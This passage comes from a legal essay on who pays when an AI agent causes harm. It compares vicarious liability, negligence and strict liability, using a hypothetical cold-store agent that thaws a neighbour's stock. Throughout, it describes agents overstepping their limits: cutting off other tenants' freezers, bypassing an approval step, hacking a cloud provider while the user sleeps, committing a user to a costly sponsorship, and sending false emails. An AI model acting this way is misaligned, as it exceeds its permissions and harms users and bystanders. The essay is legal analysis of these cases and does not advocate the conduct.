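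Kolt suggests looking at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. The first factor often applies to the developer as much as to the deployer, and the second resembles the deep-pockets argument that the UK Supreme Court rejected in *BXB*.

Kolt does not go nearly as far as Huberman and Lior. He uses agency law as a source of questions and principles for designing new rules, and says in a footnote that he is not concerned with applying it directly to AI agents. He finds most useful the part of the *Restatement* that makes principals liable for their own negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent. He suggests a comparable rule for businesses that design, deploy and supervise AI agents, but doubts whether the rule should keep the usual limit to foreseeable harm, because AI agents are so unpredictable. Without that limit, his rule would come close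 to employer-type liability, but as it stands it depends on the business itself having done something wrong.

### A test for the cold store

None of these writers proposes exactly the same rule, but their arguments point towards a test with three parts. A defendant would be liable for harm caused by an AI agent if:

(a) the defendant deployed the agent for its own purposes;

(b) the agent's conduct would have been a tort if a human had done it;

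(c) the agent acted in the course of that deployment.

Huberman's theory includes all three parts, although he does not decide who the deployer is. The expert group recommended something close to the first two and would have taken the rest from each country's law on human helpers. Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner, whose work Kolt cites, also favour a form of vicarious liability, which they call liability for digital assistance, where somebody delegates a task to software. They would give the software a limited legal status to make this possible, which Huberman and the expert group think unnecessary.

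The firm in the cold store is liable under this test. It deployed the agent to keep its food frozen and its load under the limit. A human who switched off a neighbour's unit without checking whether it was empty would have been negligent. Running the chillers was the agent's job, and it caused the loss by doing that job badly. The neighbour recovers £100,000 without having to show that anyone at the firm or the developer was careless.

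Suppose instead that the neighbour had wrongly recorded its unit as empty in the building's shared log, and the agent checked the log before switching the unit off. If a careful manager would also have relied on the log, a human who did the same would not have committed a tort, so the firm would owe nothing. Part (b) therefore keeps the rule narrower than strict liability.

Part (a) also limits the rule. If the firm had hired an independent refrigeration contractor that used its own AI agent to run the chillers, the contractor would be the deployer. The firm would normally escape liability, just as the pub operator in *Burger* escaped liability for the security company's door staff. A claimant who asks to be treated like the victim of a human worker has to accept the same limits on liability.

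The advocates disagree most about part (c). Huberman takes his approach from *Bazley v Curry* (1999), in which the Supreme Court of Canada held a children's home liable for sexual abuse by an employee because the home had given him the intimate authority over children that made the abuse more likely. Huberman would ask whether the harm was a characteristic risk of the machine's task. The deployer of a driverless car would be liable for its driving errors. But if the car experimented with saving energy, started its engine in a closed garage and poisoned someone with the fumes, the harm might fall outside the scope of the deployment.

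Lior thinks nothing an AI system does can fall outside its principal's liability because, unlike a human employee, it has no private life and cannot act for private reasons. The supermarket auditor in *Morrison*, for instance, acted for a private reason because he was pursuing a vendetta.

Suppose the frozen-food firm's agent can also send email, and it falsely tells the neighbour's customers that the neighbour sells unsafe food. On Lior's view, the firm must pay for any damage to the neighbour's reputation. Huberman might say that the risk of letting software run chillers did not include this. His version is nearer to the second stage of the English test, which requires a close connection between the wrong and the authorised work. Lior is right that an AI agent has no private motives, but a court can ask how far its conduct strayed from the job without considering motive.

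### What legislators have done

The expert group's recommendation, which came closest to becoming law, would have extended each country's existing liability for human helpers to AI, and these rules vary widely. In Germany, an employer can escape this kind of tort liability by proving that it selected and supervised the employee carefully. In Austria, an employer is liable in tort only if the helper was unfit for the job or the employer knew the helper was dangerous. Treating AI like an employee would therefore have helped German and Austrian claimants much less than English ones.

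The European Commission did not take up the recommendation. In 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped claimants obtain evidence and prove causation, but would still have required them to show fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), by the law professor Andrea Bertolini, examined the rules that remained. According to CADE's *EU study calls for overhaul of AI liability rules*, Bertolini concluded that current EU law, including the updated rules on defective products, does not deal adequately with the complexity, opacity and autonomy of AI systems.

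The 1947 Act is a more successful precedent for the advocates. It shows that a legislature can extend employer-type liability to a defendant that is not liable at common law, on the ground that similar victims deserve similar claims.

The Crown Proceedings Act is also a useful model for drafting. Parliament told judges to treat the Crown as a private person, and a modern Act could similarly require them to treat an AI agent as if it were the deployer's employee. Judges could then apply existing decisions on the course of employment, and the law on AI agents would develop along with the law on employees.

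The history also supports giving victims a legal right to compensation rather than relying on deployers to pay voluntarily. Before 1947, the Crown usually paid damages on behalf of its servants, but Lord Jowitt still wanted claimants to have a legal right. Without one, victims of an AI agent would be in a weaker position than those claimants, because there may be no employee to sue.

But this precedent supports legislation and gives judges little help, because Parliament had to provide the remedy after *Adams v Naylor*. And although the Act made the Crown a new defendant, liability still depended on a human servant committing the tort.

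### The careful deployer

Critics object that employer-type liability is unfair to a business that did everything it reasonably could. Huberman replies that employers are already in this position. Hiring a night manager is reasonable even though he may one day make a careless mistake, and the employer pays for that mistake however well it chose and trained him. Deploying an AI agent may also be reasonable, even though the agent may do something its deployer did not want. In both cases the business gives up some control to get the work done.

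The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies gave the example of a hospital whose surgical robot malfunctions unforeseeably and injures a patient. The group thought the hospital should be liable even though it had met every possible duty of care. That conclusion fits the English rule for employees more easily than the German one, which would give a careful employer a defence.

The comparison with employers shows that the advocates are consistent, but critics can reply that vicarious liability is itself an exception to the rule that people are usually liable only for their own wrongs. The advocates therefore need a separate reason to extend that exception to AI agents.

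Lior finds one in the way liability affects how often a business uses a risky system. Negligence law mainly regulates how carefully a business does something, and much less how often. Suppose that one night in a thousand the frozen-food firm's agent makes a mistake that costs a neighbour £100,000, however carefully the firm supervises it. Each night then costs the neighbours £100 on average. If the firm has to pay for these mistakes, it will use the agent only when that saves more than £100 a night. If it pays only for its own carelessness, it will use the agent even if that saves only £5 a night.

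Some critics worry that this would discourage useful technology. Lior discusses the American writers Gary Marchant and Rachel Lindor, who would protect makers of driverless cars from liability because even imperfect driverless cars should be safer than human drivers. In 1986 the US Congress gave vaccine manufacturers similar protection, limiting their liability and setting up a fund for people injured by vaccines. Lior replies that protection without such a fund would make victims subsidise the technology, and that even with one, manufacturers would have less reason to make their products safer.

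The expert group accepted that strict liability might make some businesses hesitate, but thought that uncertainty about liability would deter them more. Under a clear rule, a deployer at least knows what it may have to pay, and an insurer can price the risk.

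## The case for holding a deployer only to its own duties

English law already gives the neighbour in the cold store a claim if the frozen-food firm, or someone working for it, was careless. Many lawyers think that is enough. They would make a deployer pay when people chose, set up or supervised an AI agent badly, or when the deployer broke some stricter duty that it owed the victim anyway. The agent's behaviour would be evidence of what those people had done wrong, but it would not by itself make the deployer liable.

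### The Taskforce's legal statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published the fullest account of this position in July 2026. Six barristers, including Lavy and Munden, drafted the legal statement with advice from a wider group of experts that included Ryan Abbott, whose crane example supports the comparison with a human worker.

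The statement does not bind judges, but they may well take notice of it. Tom Whittaker, another of the experts, notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* that courts have often cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. The statement covers only unintended harm, leaves aside issues arising from public authorities' use of AI, and proposes no reforms. It is therefore good evidence of current English law, but it does not address whether Parliament should change that law.

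The Taskforce reasons that an AI system is not a person and cannot commit a tort, so nobody can be vicariously liable for what it does. A firm can still be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses an AI system. If the firm's engineer carelessly gives the agent control of the wrong freezers, the engineer has committed a tort and the firm is liable for it in the usual way. The neighbour therefore needs to find a careless person, though that person can be quite junior.

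The Taskforce expects contracts to settle many disputes before tort law is needed. A business can promise a result as well as reasonable care. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* gives the example of a developer that guarantees a certain level of accuracy and is in breach if its system falls short, however careful the developer was. Similarly, if the firm had promised to keep the neighbour's unit below minus 18°C, the neighbour could sue on that promise. Without such a promise, the neighbour would normally have to prove negligence.

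### Suing the cold-store firm in negligence

The neighbour would have to show that the firm owed it a duty of care, that the firm fell below the standard of a reasonable operator, and that this caused a foreseeable loss. The duty should be as easy to establish as it was with the night manager, because controlling the neighbour's freezer with software makes little difference to whether the firm owes one. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* gives the example of a radiologist, who owes the patient a duty of care whether or not AI helps to read the scan.

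Most of the argument would be about what the firm did before and during the night in question. Anirudh Mandagere's *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026), a guide for personal injury lawyers, lists the main points a court would examine: which AI system the defendant used and how it was tested, whether the defendant took reasonable steps to select it, and whether it was reasonable to use AI at all. Industry guidance and expert witnesses would help the judge decide what a reasonable operator would have done. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) reports that, under paragraph 62 of the Taskforce's statement, the standard for professionals depends on the profession, the task and the situation.

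The neighbour might first argue that the firm chose the agent carelessly, perhaps by buying a product its maker had tested only on office heating and never asking how it would treat frozen food. The neighbour probably has a stronger argument about the agent's permissions. The agent could have kept the load under the limit by adjusting the firm's own units, so the firm had little reason to let it switch off other people's without approval. A written instruction might not have been enough, since the coding agent described to IMDA bypassed an approval step. A careful firm would have blocked the command in the chiller controls.

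Testing would matter too. The firm could have run the agent in a simulated cold store for a few hundred nights with a raised load. If the agent had switched off a freezer with food in it on three of those nights, the firm would have known about the danger before any real food was at risk.

The neighbour could also argue that the deployer failed to supervise the agent properly. Frozen food takes hours to thaw, so an alarm that woke somebody when the temperature began to rise might have saved the stock. The neighbour could win on this argument even if nobody could have predicted what the agent would do, because a reasonable operator also guards against faults it can't identify in advance. The argument would be much weaker if the agent had sent a damaging email, because nobody can call an email back.

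The neighbour must also prove that better precautions would have prevented the loss. That could be hard if the firm kept no record of what the agent did. But Mandagere explains that a court may treat the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically where the defendant's own breach of duty made the facts difficult to prove. Experts may also be able to run an experiment that would be impossible with a human night manager. If the same version of the agent is still available, they could run it through the same night 1,000 times with an approval step in place. If the food survived in 900 of those runs, the neighbour would have strong evidence that the missing step caused the loss.

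The firm might argue that the real cause of the loss was the agent's decision, not the firm's own carelessness. The Taskforce thinks this argument is unlikely to work. It compares an autonomous AI system to a child, whose actions usually do not release a careless adult from liability, even when the child acts deliberately. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the Taskforce's conclusion that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

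That sentence most naturally means that a deployer who has been proved careless cannot use the agent's independence as an excuse. Read alone, it sounds almost like employer-type liability, but it is part of the discussion of causation, and the Taskforce accepts elsewhere that there is generally no liability without fault.

Pinsent Masons reports of this part of the statement that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. A&O Shearman, by contrast, reports that the Taskforce concedes courts may struggle to hold providers of more autonomous AI liable unless they develop the existing law. Both can be true, since greater autonomy gives a business more reason to take precautions but also makes particular accidents harder to foresee.

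### When every precaution fails

Suppose the firm did all this properly. It bought an agent with a good record in cold stores, blocked the command that switches off other people's units, ran the simulations and installed temperature alarms. Freezers have a defrost cycle that briefly stops the cooling to melt ice on the coils, and the alarms pause while it runs. One night the agent keeps the load down by repeatedly starting the neighbour's defrost cycle, and by morning £100,000 of the neighbour's stock has thawed. Nobody in the trade has seen a controller do this before.

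The neighbour's negligence claim would probably fail. Mandagere notes that such a claim may fail where a reasonable programmer would have found it difficult to predict how the system would fail, and the same reasoning should protect a deployer. Clyde & Co describes a similar case in medicine, where a patient's claim fails because the doctor was not negligent in reasonably relying on an AI system that turned out to be wrong. In the words of the statement quoted by Freshfields, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", which here means on the neighbour.

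Judges could avoid that result by raising the standard of care. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the Taskforce's draft considered cases where professionals cannot predict or explain what an AI system will do. Depending on the case, a court might accept that they could reasonably do only so much checking, or it might decide that they should not have used AI at all. A judge who took the stricter view of the cold store could say that nobody should leave such an unpredictable system unsupervised at night with other people's food.

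This flexibility is attractive, but it makes the deployer's position less certain. If judges readily decide that using an agent was careless in itself, a deployer will pay for many accidents that it could have prevented only by keeping the night manager. If they rarely do, the neighbour is worse off than it would have been with the manager.

Keeping the manager might sometimes also be negligent. According to Clyde & Co, paragraph 67 of the statement gives the example of a radiologist who could be negligent for not using an AI system good at finding tumours. If agents become much better than people at running freezers, a firm that refuses to use one may have to explain why. Supporters of a negligence standard regard this as a strength, because a court can consider the accidents a technology prevents as well as those it causes.

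### Hospitals, employers and non-delegable duties

Some deployers would have to pay damages even though they had been careful. A hospital has a non-delegable duty to see that its patients receive careful treatment, whoever provides it. The Taskforce applies this duty to AI in paragraph 36, saying that an NHS trust that uses another company's AI diagnostic tool cannot escape liability for a defect by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is an integral part of the care the trust has undertaken to provide. The trust could then ask the developer to contribute to the damages.

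Employers owe their staff a similar duty to provide a safe system of work. Suppose the agent restarts a fan while one of the firm's technicians is repairing it, and the blades injure her. She may have a claim even if the firm's managers took every reasonable step themselves, but the neighbour whose food the same agent spoiled probably has no such claim.

The difference comes from the relationship between the parties. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a schoolgirl suffered a serious brain injury during a swimming lesson that a contractor provided. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority owed her a non-delegable duty because she was a child in its care and swimming was part of the education it had to provide. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) stress in *New tech old law part 2* that such duties are rare, and mention prisons, care homes and schools as places where they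 may arise. A business that rents the next freezer is not in anyone's care and can protect itself.

The position is less clear if a hospital's AI tool makes a mistake and nobody, including the developer, was careless. In *Woodland* the authority was answerable for a contractor's negligence, and a duty to see that care is taken does not normally guarantee that nothing will go wrong. Yet Mishcon de Reya summarises the Taskforce as saying that a party with such a duty is likely to be liable when AI causes the harm the party had to protect against, even if the party was not negligent in allowing the AI to be used.

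A trust can be liable on that basis when the developer was careless. To hold it liable when no human had failed, a judge would have to treat the tool's misreading of a scan as a failure of care in itself. That is very close to the comparison with a human radiologist that the Taskforce rejects when it discusses vicarious liability.

### Moffatt v Air Canada

The best-known decision on a deployer's liability for AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's small claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal. According to the decision, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date of their ticket, but it linked to a page that said the airline did not accept applications after travel.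 Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for flights between Vancouver and Toronto, applied for the reduction and was refused.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. He called it "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's description of the airline's argument, although it became famous as the airline's own.

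Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and it made no difference whether a customer got information from a chatbot or an ordinary page. He therefore did not need to decide whether the chatbot was like an employee or whether software could commit a tort. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false or misleading information on which they reasonably rely. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was a customer, and it had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate.

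Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and tribunal fees. The case supports holding deployers to their own duties, since the airline was liable for its own carelessness. But Rivers had very little evidence of what the airline had done carelessly. Air Canada did not tell him what kind of chatbot it used, and he did not discuss how the airline had tested or monitored it. He seems to have inferred a lack of care largely from the wrong answer and the airline's failure to explain why customers should have to check it against another page.

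An airline that could show careful testing might therefore have a better defence. But if tribunals keep drawing the same inference, deployers will find it hard to win even when they have been careful.

The decision also does not bind English judges. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that there is no English authority on whether AI can make a statement on behalf of a person or company. The Taskforce thinks a business may be liable if it presents a chatbot as speaking for it. That would cover an airline's customer service chatbot, but it would not help the cold-store neighbour, which lost its food because of something the agent did rather than anything the neighbour was told.

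### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has rejected Air Canada's argument by statute. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing as a defence that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which describes it as narrow.

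California's AB 316 creates no new liability. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's June 2025 analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)*, claimants must still prove every element of their case. The committee knew of no defendant who had used the autonomy defence successfully, and gave Air Canada as an example of one who had tried. Even a group that supported the bill said it would not make cases easier to prove.

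Business groups worried that the ban might prevent defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final text deals with this by allowing evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

Under this law, the frozen-food firm could not defend itself by saying the agent acted on its own. It could still show that nobody could have foreseen the repeated defrosting, and the neighbour would have to prove that the firm was careless. California's position is therefore much the same as the Taskforce's.

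### The model's conduct or the company's

The case so far mainly describes existing law, but Ketan Ramakrishnan, a professor at Yale Law School, argues that negligence is also the better rule. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which is about the companies that develop AI models, he criticises proposals for vicarious liability, including Lior's. He thinks courts should consider whether the company behaved reasonably in releasing a model that might be dangerous, not whether the model behaved reasonably.

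In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a user asks a model whether a poisonous mushroom is edible, the model says yes, and the user eats it and becomes seriously ill. If the model made up the answer, a court might call it negligent by comparing it with a professional who invents information for a client. If the model instead found the answer in a database that its developer had connected to it, the court would have to decide whether it was reasonable for the model to trust the database. If it was, the model was not negligent and the developer would not be vicariously liable, even if the developer had been careless in supplying bad information. He thinks it absurd for the developer to escape liability on that ground.

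In another example, a user tells a company's chatbot things that suggest she is suicidal, and it stores the conversation. A week later she asks a second chatbot from the same company about tall buildings nearby, and it tells her how high they are. The second chatbot had no access to the earlier conversation, so it is hard to call it negligent. The case against the company would have been stronger if she had asked the first chatbot. Ramakrishnan argues that liability should depend on whether the company could and should have noticed the warning signs and kept all its models from giving her the information, not on which chatbot she happened to use.

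He also thinks judging the model could encourage companies to choose the wrong precautions. A developer might train a model to refuse users who seem malicious, or check users' identities before giving them a model that helps more readily. If the developer has to pay whenever its model acts carelessly, it has a reason to prefer the training, even if identity checks would prevent at least as much misuse.

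Ramakrishnan thinks the present law of negligence is inadequate. He would let a claimant put a case to a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model does something very like a deliberate wrong, or clearly fails to perform as safely as people are entitled to expect. English judges, who normally decide such claims without a jury, can already infer negligence from some accidents that do not usually happen if people take care. If a judge drew a similar inference here, the neighbour could start by showing that the agent had stopped a full freezer, and the firm would then need to produce evidence of its precautions.

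He admits that vicarious liability would help some victims whom American negligence law leaves without a remedy. His other objections are that the doctrine's scope is limited and that it is difficult to decide when a model has been negligent.

### Do the examples work for deployers?

The mushroom example has a close equivalent in the cold store. Suppose a clerk at the firm carelessly lists the neighbour's full unit as empty, and the agent relies on the list. If a careful night manager would also have relied on it, the neighbour would recover nothing under employer-type liability for the agent, as with the mistaken entry in the shared log. But the firm is vicariously liable for the clerk's carelessness.

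The same thing would happen if the night manager had relied on the list. Employers are already liable for their own negligence and for their employees' torts, and advocates of employer-type liability for AI can keep both rules. Ramakrishnan accepts that his examples do not rule out using vicarious liability alongside negligence. The mushroom case shows that judging the agent's conduct is not enough by itself, which is a much weaker objection than one that rules out vicarious liability.

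The two-chatbot example is more troublesome, because dividing the work between agents could reduce the firm's liability. The firm might use one agent to keep stock records and another to control the power. Only the first has a record that the neighbour's unit is full, and each may have done its own task reasonably well. A court could respond by comparing the whole system with one person doing the whole job, who would have known what was in the freezer. That comparison is easier to make for a deployer, which has given its agents a particular job, than for a developer that offers several chatbots to the public.

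His point about incentives also applies, at least in principle. Suppose an alarm would leave the neighbour with one loss a year, always caused by the agent's carelessness, while better instructions would leave two a year that even a careful human would have caused. Under employer-type liability, the firm would pay £100,000 a year with the alarm and nothing with the better instructions, even though the better instructions would leave the neighbour with twice the losses. Employers have a similar incentive with human staff, because they are not vicariously liable for accidents in which no employee was at fault.

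The examples also carry over less well to deployers because a court will usually have less conduct to examine. Developers decide how to train a model, what tests to run and when to release it, while a deployer usually buys a finished product. The deployer can control the agent's permissions and install an alarm, but it often can't find out why the model behaves as it does. There will therefore be more cases in which a deployer did everything it reasonably could and the agent still caused harm.

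In those cases, the victim recovers nothing from the deployer in negligence and may not do any better against the developer. A&O Shearman reports the Taskforce's view that the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care for unforeseeable uses of it. A claim against the developer of a specialised refrigeration agent would be easier, but the neighbour would still have to prove that the developer had been careless.

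## The case for strict liability or for suing the developer

The neighbour whose stock thawed because the agent kept starting the defrost cycle will probably recover nothing in negligence if the firm and the developer were both careful. Vicarious liability would help only if judges or Parliament first treated software like an employee. Some lawyers would avoid that step by making the deployer pay for harm its agent causes even if nobody was careless, or by giving the victim a claim against the developer.

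### Strict liability for the deployer

Under the simplest version of strict liability, the frozen-food firm would pay whenever its agent damaged someone else's property, and no court would have to compare the agent with a careful night manager. If a faulty sensor from another company showed the neighbour's unit as empty, the firm would owe £100,000 under strict liability but nothing under employer-type liability, as with the mistaken entry in the shared log.

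English law has a few torts of this kind. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst into a neighbouring mine, and the House of Lords held the mill owner liable although he had not been negligent. The rule covers people who bring something onto their land that is likely to do damage if it escapes. Some of the lawyers whom IMDA gathered in Singapore thought an escape was a useful analogy for an AI agent's unexpected behaviour, while others were wary of calling AI agents dangerous things.

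The doubters have the better argument in English law. Since *Transco v Stockport* (2003), judges have confined the rule to exceptionally dangerous things, and something harmful must escape from the defendant's land. The agent stopped the neighbour's freezer by sending a command, so nothing escaped from the firm's part of the cold store. A strict rule for deployers would therefore almost certainly need an Act of Parliament.

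### Alice and the midnight class

IMDA's group compared negligence with strict liability in a hypothetical case. Company Y provides a personal assistant agent that operates a computer by clicking and typing. Its terms warn that the agent may take unexpected actions, and they make users responsible for those actions. A customer, Alice, gives the agent access to a document, stored with cloud provider Z, that contains her contact and card details. She tells the agent to ask her before doing anything high-impact.

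One day Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks Z's servers to get her details. The hack prolongs the downtime and exposes other people's documents, and some of those people lose money to identity thieves. In its written reasoning, the agent describes the hack as a high-impact action that it would normally raise with Alice, but she is asleep and the class might fill up.

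A negligence claim by Z or the other victims could fail at several points. Company Y may have been best placed to prevent the hack, but a duty to everyone its agent might harm would be a duty to the whole world. The victims would also have to show what somebody should have done differently. The developer could have trained the model more thoroughly to refuse illegal acts, and Y could have tested how well it followed instructions. Alice could have watched it work, but an assistant is much less useful if it needs constant supervision. The group suggested judging her as a "reasonable non-technical user".

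Causation is difficult too. The agent's written reasoning suggests that better instructions from Alice would have made no difference, because the agent set aside the ones it had. But such reasoning does not always accurately record how a model reached its decision. A court might also find the loss too remote, since hacking a cloud provider is very different from booking a class.

The lawyers disagreed about how much that last problem matters. Liability in negligence generally depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen the type of harm, not the way it came about. A company that deploys a trading agent can foresee financial losses, even if it can't foresee that the agent will cause them by stealing from other users' accounts. By the same reasoning, thawed food is a foreseeable result of letting software run freezers, even if nobody foresaw the trick with the defrost cycle.

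Some members went further and argued that agents are already known for surprising behaviour, so everyone who builds or uses one has foreseen the risk. That is too general to settle a negligence claim, because the frozen-food firm can know that its agent may do something strange without knowing which precaution to take. The neighbour still has to prove that the firm took too few. The group did not decide who should bear the loss when everyone was careful and the agent caused harm anyway.

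Under the strict liability scheme the group considered, several companies, such as the model developer, the system provider and the deployer, would be liable together. The victim could claim from any of them, and they would then divide the cost. The cold-store neighbour could choose which company to sue, which employer-type liability does not allow. That would matter if the firm had gone into liquidation, as the security company did in *Burger*.

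Members who opposed strict liability worried that an agent's mistakes could spread widely, leaving businesses with open-ended risks. They also objected that the law would treat careful and careless companies alike, though this objection is weakened by the fact that a careful company should have fewer accidents to pay for. Other members replied that even a careful company had chosen to release or use something it knew was unpredictable.

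The group discussed compromises including a cap on damages, a rule only for high-risk uses, and a limit to victims one or two steps away from the agent. It also discussed applying strict liability only where a business deals with consumers, which would exclude the neighbour. The group made no recommendation. Its members included people from Google, Meta and OpenAI as well as academics and private lawyers, and the discussion paper does not say who held which view.

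### The EU's directive on defective products

The EU has chosen to make the developer strictly liable. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of fault. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's machine or in the cloud. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the rules cover only products that first go on sale or into use after 9 December 2026. They will not apply in England, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the EU's 1985 directive.

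Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable uses and whether it can keep learning after release. According to the directive's introductory notes, a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" and that behaviour causes harm. The manufacturer cannot avoid liability by warning customers that an agent may misbehave or by excluding it in a contract.

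The developer of the defrosting agent would therefore have to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available. Showing that it had tested the agent as thoroughly as any reasonable competitor would not be enough. If a few hundred simulated nights would have revealed the problem, this defence should fail. The relevant period also includes the time when the developer can still update the software, so the defence would become much harder to use after the first accident. Member states may remove the defence for some products.

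Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. A claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works to get this help.

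A business that only uses an AI system is usually outside the directive, which makes these companies liable:

- the manufacturer of the product, and the manufacturer of any defective component;
- if the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer and its authorised representative, or, if there is neither, a company that handles its storage and delivery;
- a distributor or, in some cases, an online marketplace that fails to identify one of these companies within a month of the victim's request.

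A deployer can still become a manufacturer in law by developing an agent for its own use, putting its own name on someone else's agent, or substantially modifying an agent and putting it into service. Connecting a finished agent to the chillers and giving it a goal would probably not make the deployer a manufacturer. Retraining an office-heating agent to run freezers might, if the developer had not allowed for that use, because it changes both the agent's purpose and the danger.

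Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to their private data or to their property, unless the property is used exclusively for professional purposes. Financial loss, a breach of privacy or discrimination is not enough by itself for a claim.

The neighbour would therefore recover none of its £100,000 under these rules, even if the cold store were in France. A caterer who kept her family's food in the same unit could claim for that food but not for her stock. But the technician injured by a fan when the agent restarted it could sue the developer without showing that anyone had been careless.

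Employer-type liability would cover the neighbour's stock. The directive does not affect other grounds of liability, so it does not prevent an EU country from introducing this one. The two rules would work well together. A person injured by an employee can sue both the employee and the employer, and in the case of an AI agent the developer could replace the employee as the other defendant.

### Businesses that choose the agent and people who do not

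*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) gives an economic argument for making developers strictly liable. It distinguishes deployers who choose to rely on an agent from outsiders who have no choice.

Suppose the agent lets the frozen-food firm's own stock thaw. The firm chose the agent and could have limited its powers or checked its work, so bearing the loss gives it a reason to use the agent sensibly. If buyers knew exactly how reliable each agent was, they would choose the better ones, and developers would have enough reason to improve their agents. But developers can't tell buyers everything about a system they can't fully predict. For highly complex systems, Herbosch therefore thinks the developer should be strictly liable even to its own customer, but pay less if the customer was careless.

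The neighbour did not choose the agent. Herbosch's examples of such outsiders are a cyclist hit by a partly self-driving car and a patient who does not know that AI is reading a scan. Leaving the loss with these people does nothing to prevent future accidents, because they could not have avoided the harm. He would let them claim against both the developer and the deployer.

Under Herbosch's final scheme, the developer would be strictly liable, while the deployer's duty would grow with its knowledge of the system. He writes at one point that both need strict liability, but he ultimately rejects it for deployers as too inflexible. If the developer had warned the firm that the agent sometimes interrupted other tenants' cooling, and the firm used it anyway, the firm's liability would be close to strict. If nobody knew about the defrost trick, the developer would probably pay the whole £100,000.

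The neighbour would then recover as much as under employer-type liability, but from a company that it may never have heard of and that may be abroad. The neighbour is also less helpless than the cyclist or the patient, because it knows that it shares a building and could install its own temperature alarm. Herbosch accepts that how outsiders manage a risk becomes relevant when they know about it.

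Herbosch would not always make the developer bear the full cost. Driverless cars may make roads safer for people who never buy one, and developers can't charge those people for the benefit. He suggests using compulsory insurance or public subsidies to spread some of the losses across society. The argument for sparing the developer is weak for a freezer agent, since most of the benefit goes to the firm that pays for the agent.

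Herbosch's scheme would also need a change in the law. American product liability law usually treats an AI system's mistake as a design defect, so liability depends on whether the design was reasonable. Herbosch suggests treating inadequate training as a manufacturing defect instead, because strict liability already applies to manufacturing defects.

Herbosch mentions vicarious liability only in a footnote, where he calls discussion of it for AI agents "equally misplaced", alongside proposals to give AI systems legal personality. Yet under his scheme the firm would not be liable in the defrost case, although an employer would have to pay if a careless manager did the same thing. If the developer were insolvent or out of reach, the neighbour would get nothing.

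### Using the log to decide who is liable

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes that courts read the log of what the user asked for and what the agent did, and find the step where the agent departed from the job it was given. Yao would not decide in advance whether the user or the developer should be liable.

One of Yao's examples comes from a *New York Times* report. A man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs to sponsor the event. He could not afford it and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

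Yao regards the sponsorship as an unauthorised way of pursuing an authorised goal. He compares the man to someone who hires an independent contractor and is usually not liable for how the contractor works. Liability would move to the developer or deployer that allowed the agent to make large financial commitments without asking the man. If he had knowingly let the agent spend his money as it chose, he might have to share the blame.

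An agent may instead adopt a goal that nobody gave it. Yao compares this to an employee's "frolic", the old legal term for going off on one's own business. An employer is not liable for a frolic, so in Yao's view the user would not be liable either, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design. Where a person controls every step, as with a calculator, Yao would apply ordinary product law.

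To sort cases into these groups, a court would ask four questions about the harmful step:

1. Had a human set an overall goal?
2. Does the log show a chain of steps connecting that goal to the harm?
3. Was the step within the agent's permissions?
4. Was it a high-risk step, for instance one that was irreversible or affected other people, and did the agent take it without asking for confirmation?

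In the cold store, the firm set the goal of keeping the load under the limit, and the agent switched off the neighbour's unit to achieve it. The agent asked nobody first, though the action was irreversible and affected somebody else. Yao would probably hold the developer liable if it had built the agent without an approval step, and the firm liable if it had turned that step off.

The developer would, however, be strictly liable for the false email about the neighbour's food, because it had nothing to do with the load. That would help the neighbour, since Huberman's version of employer-type liability might not cover the email.

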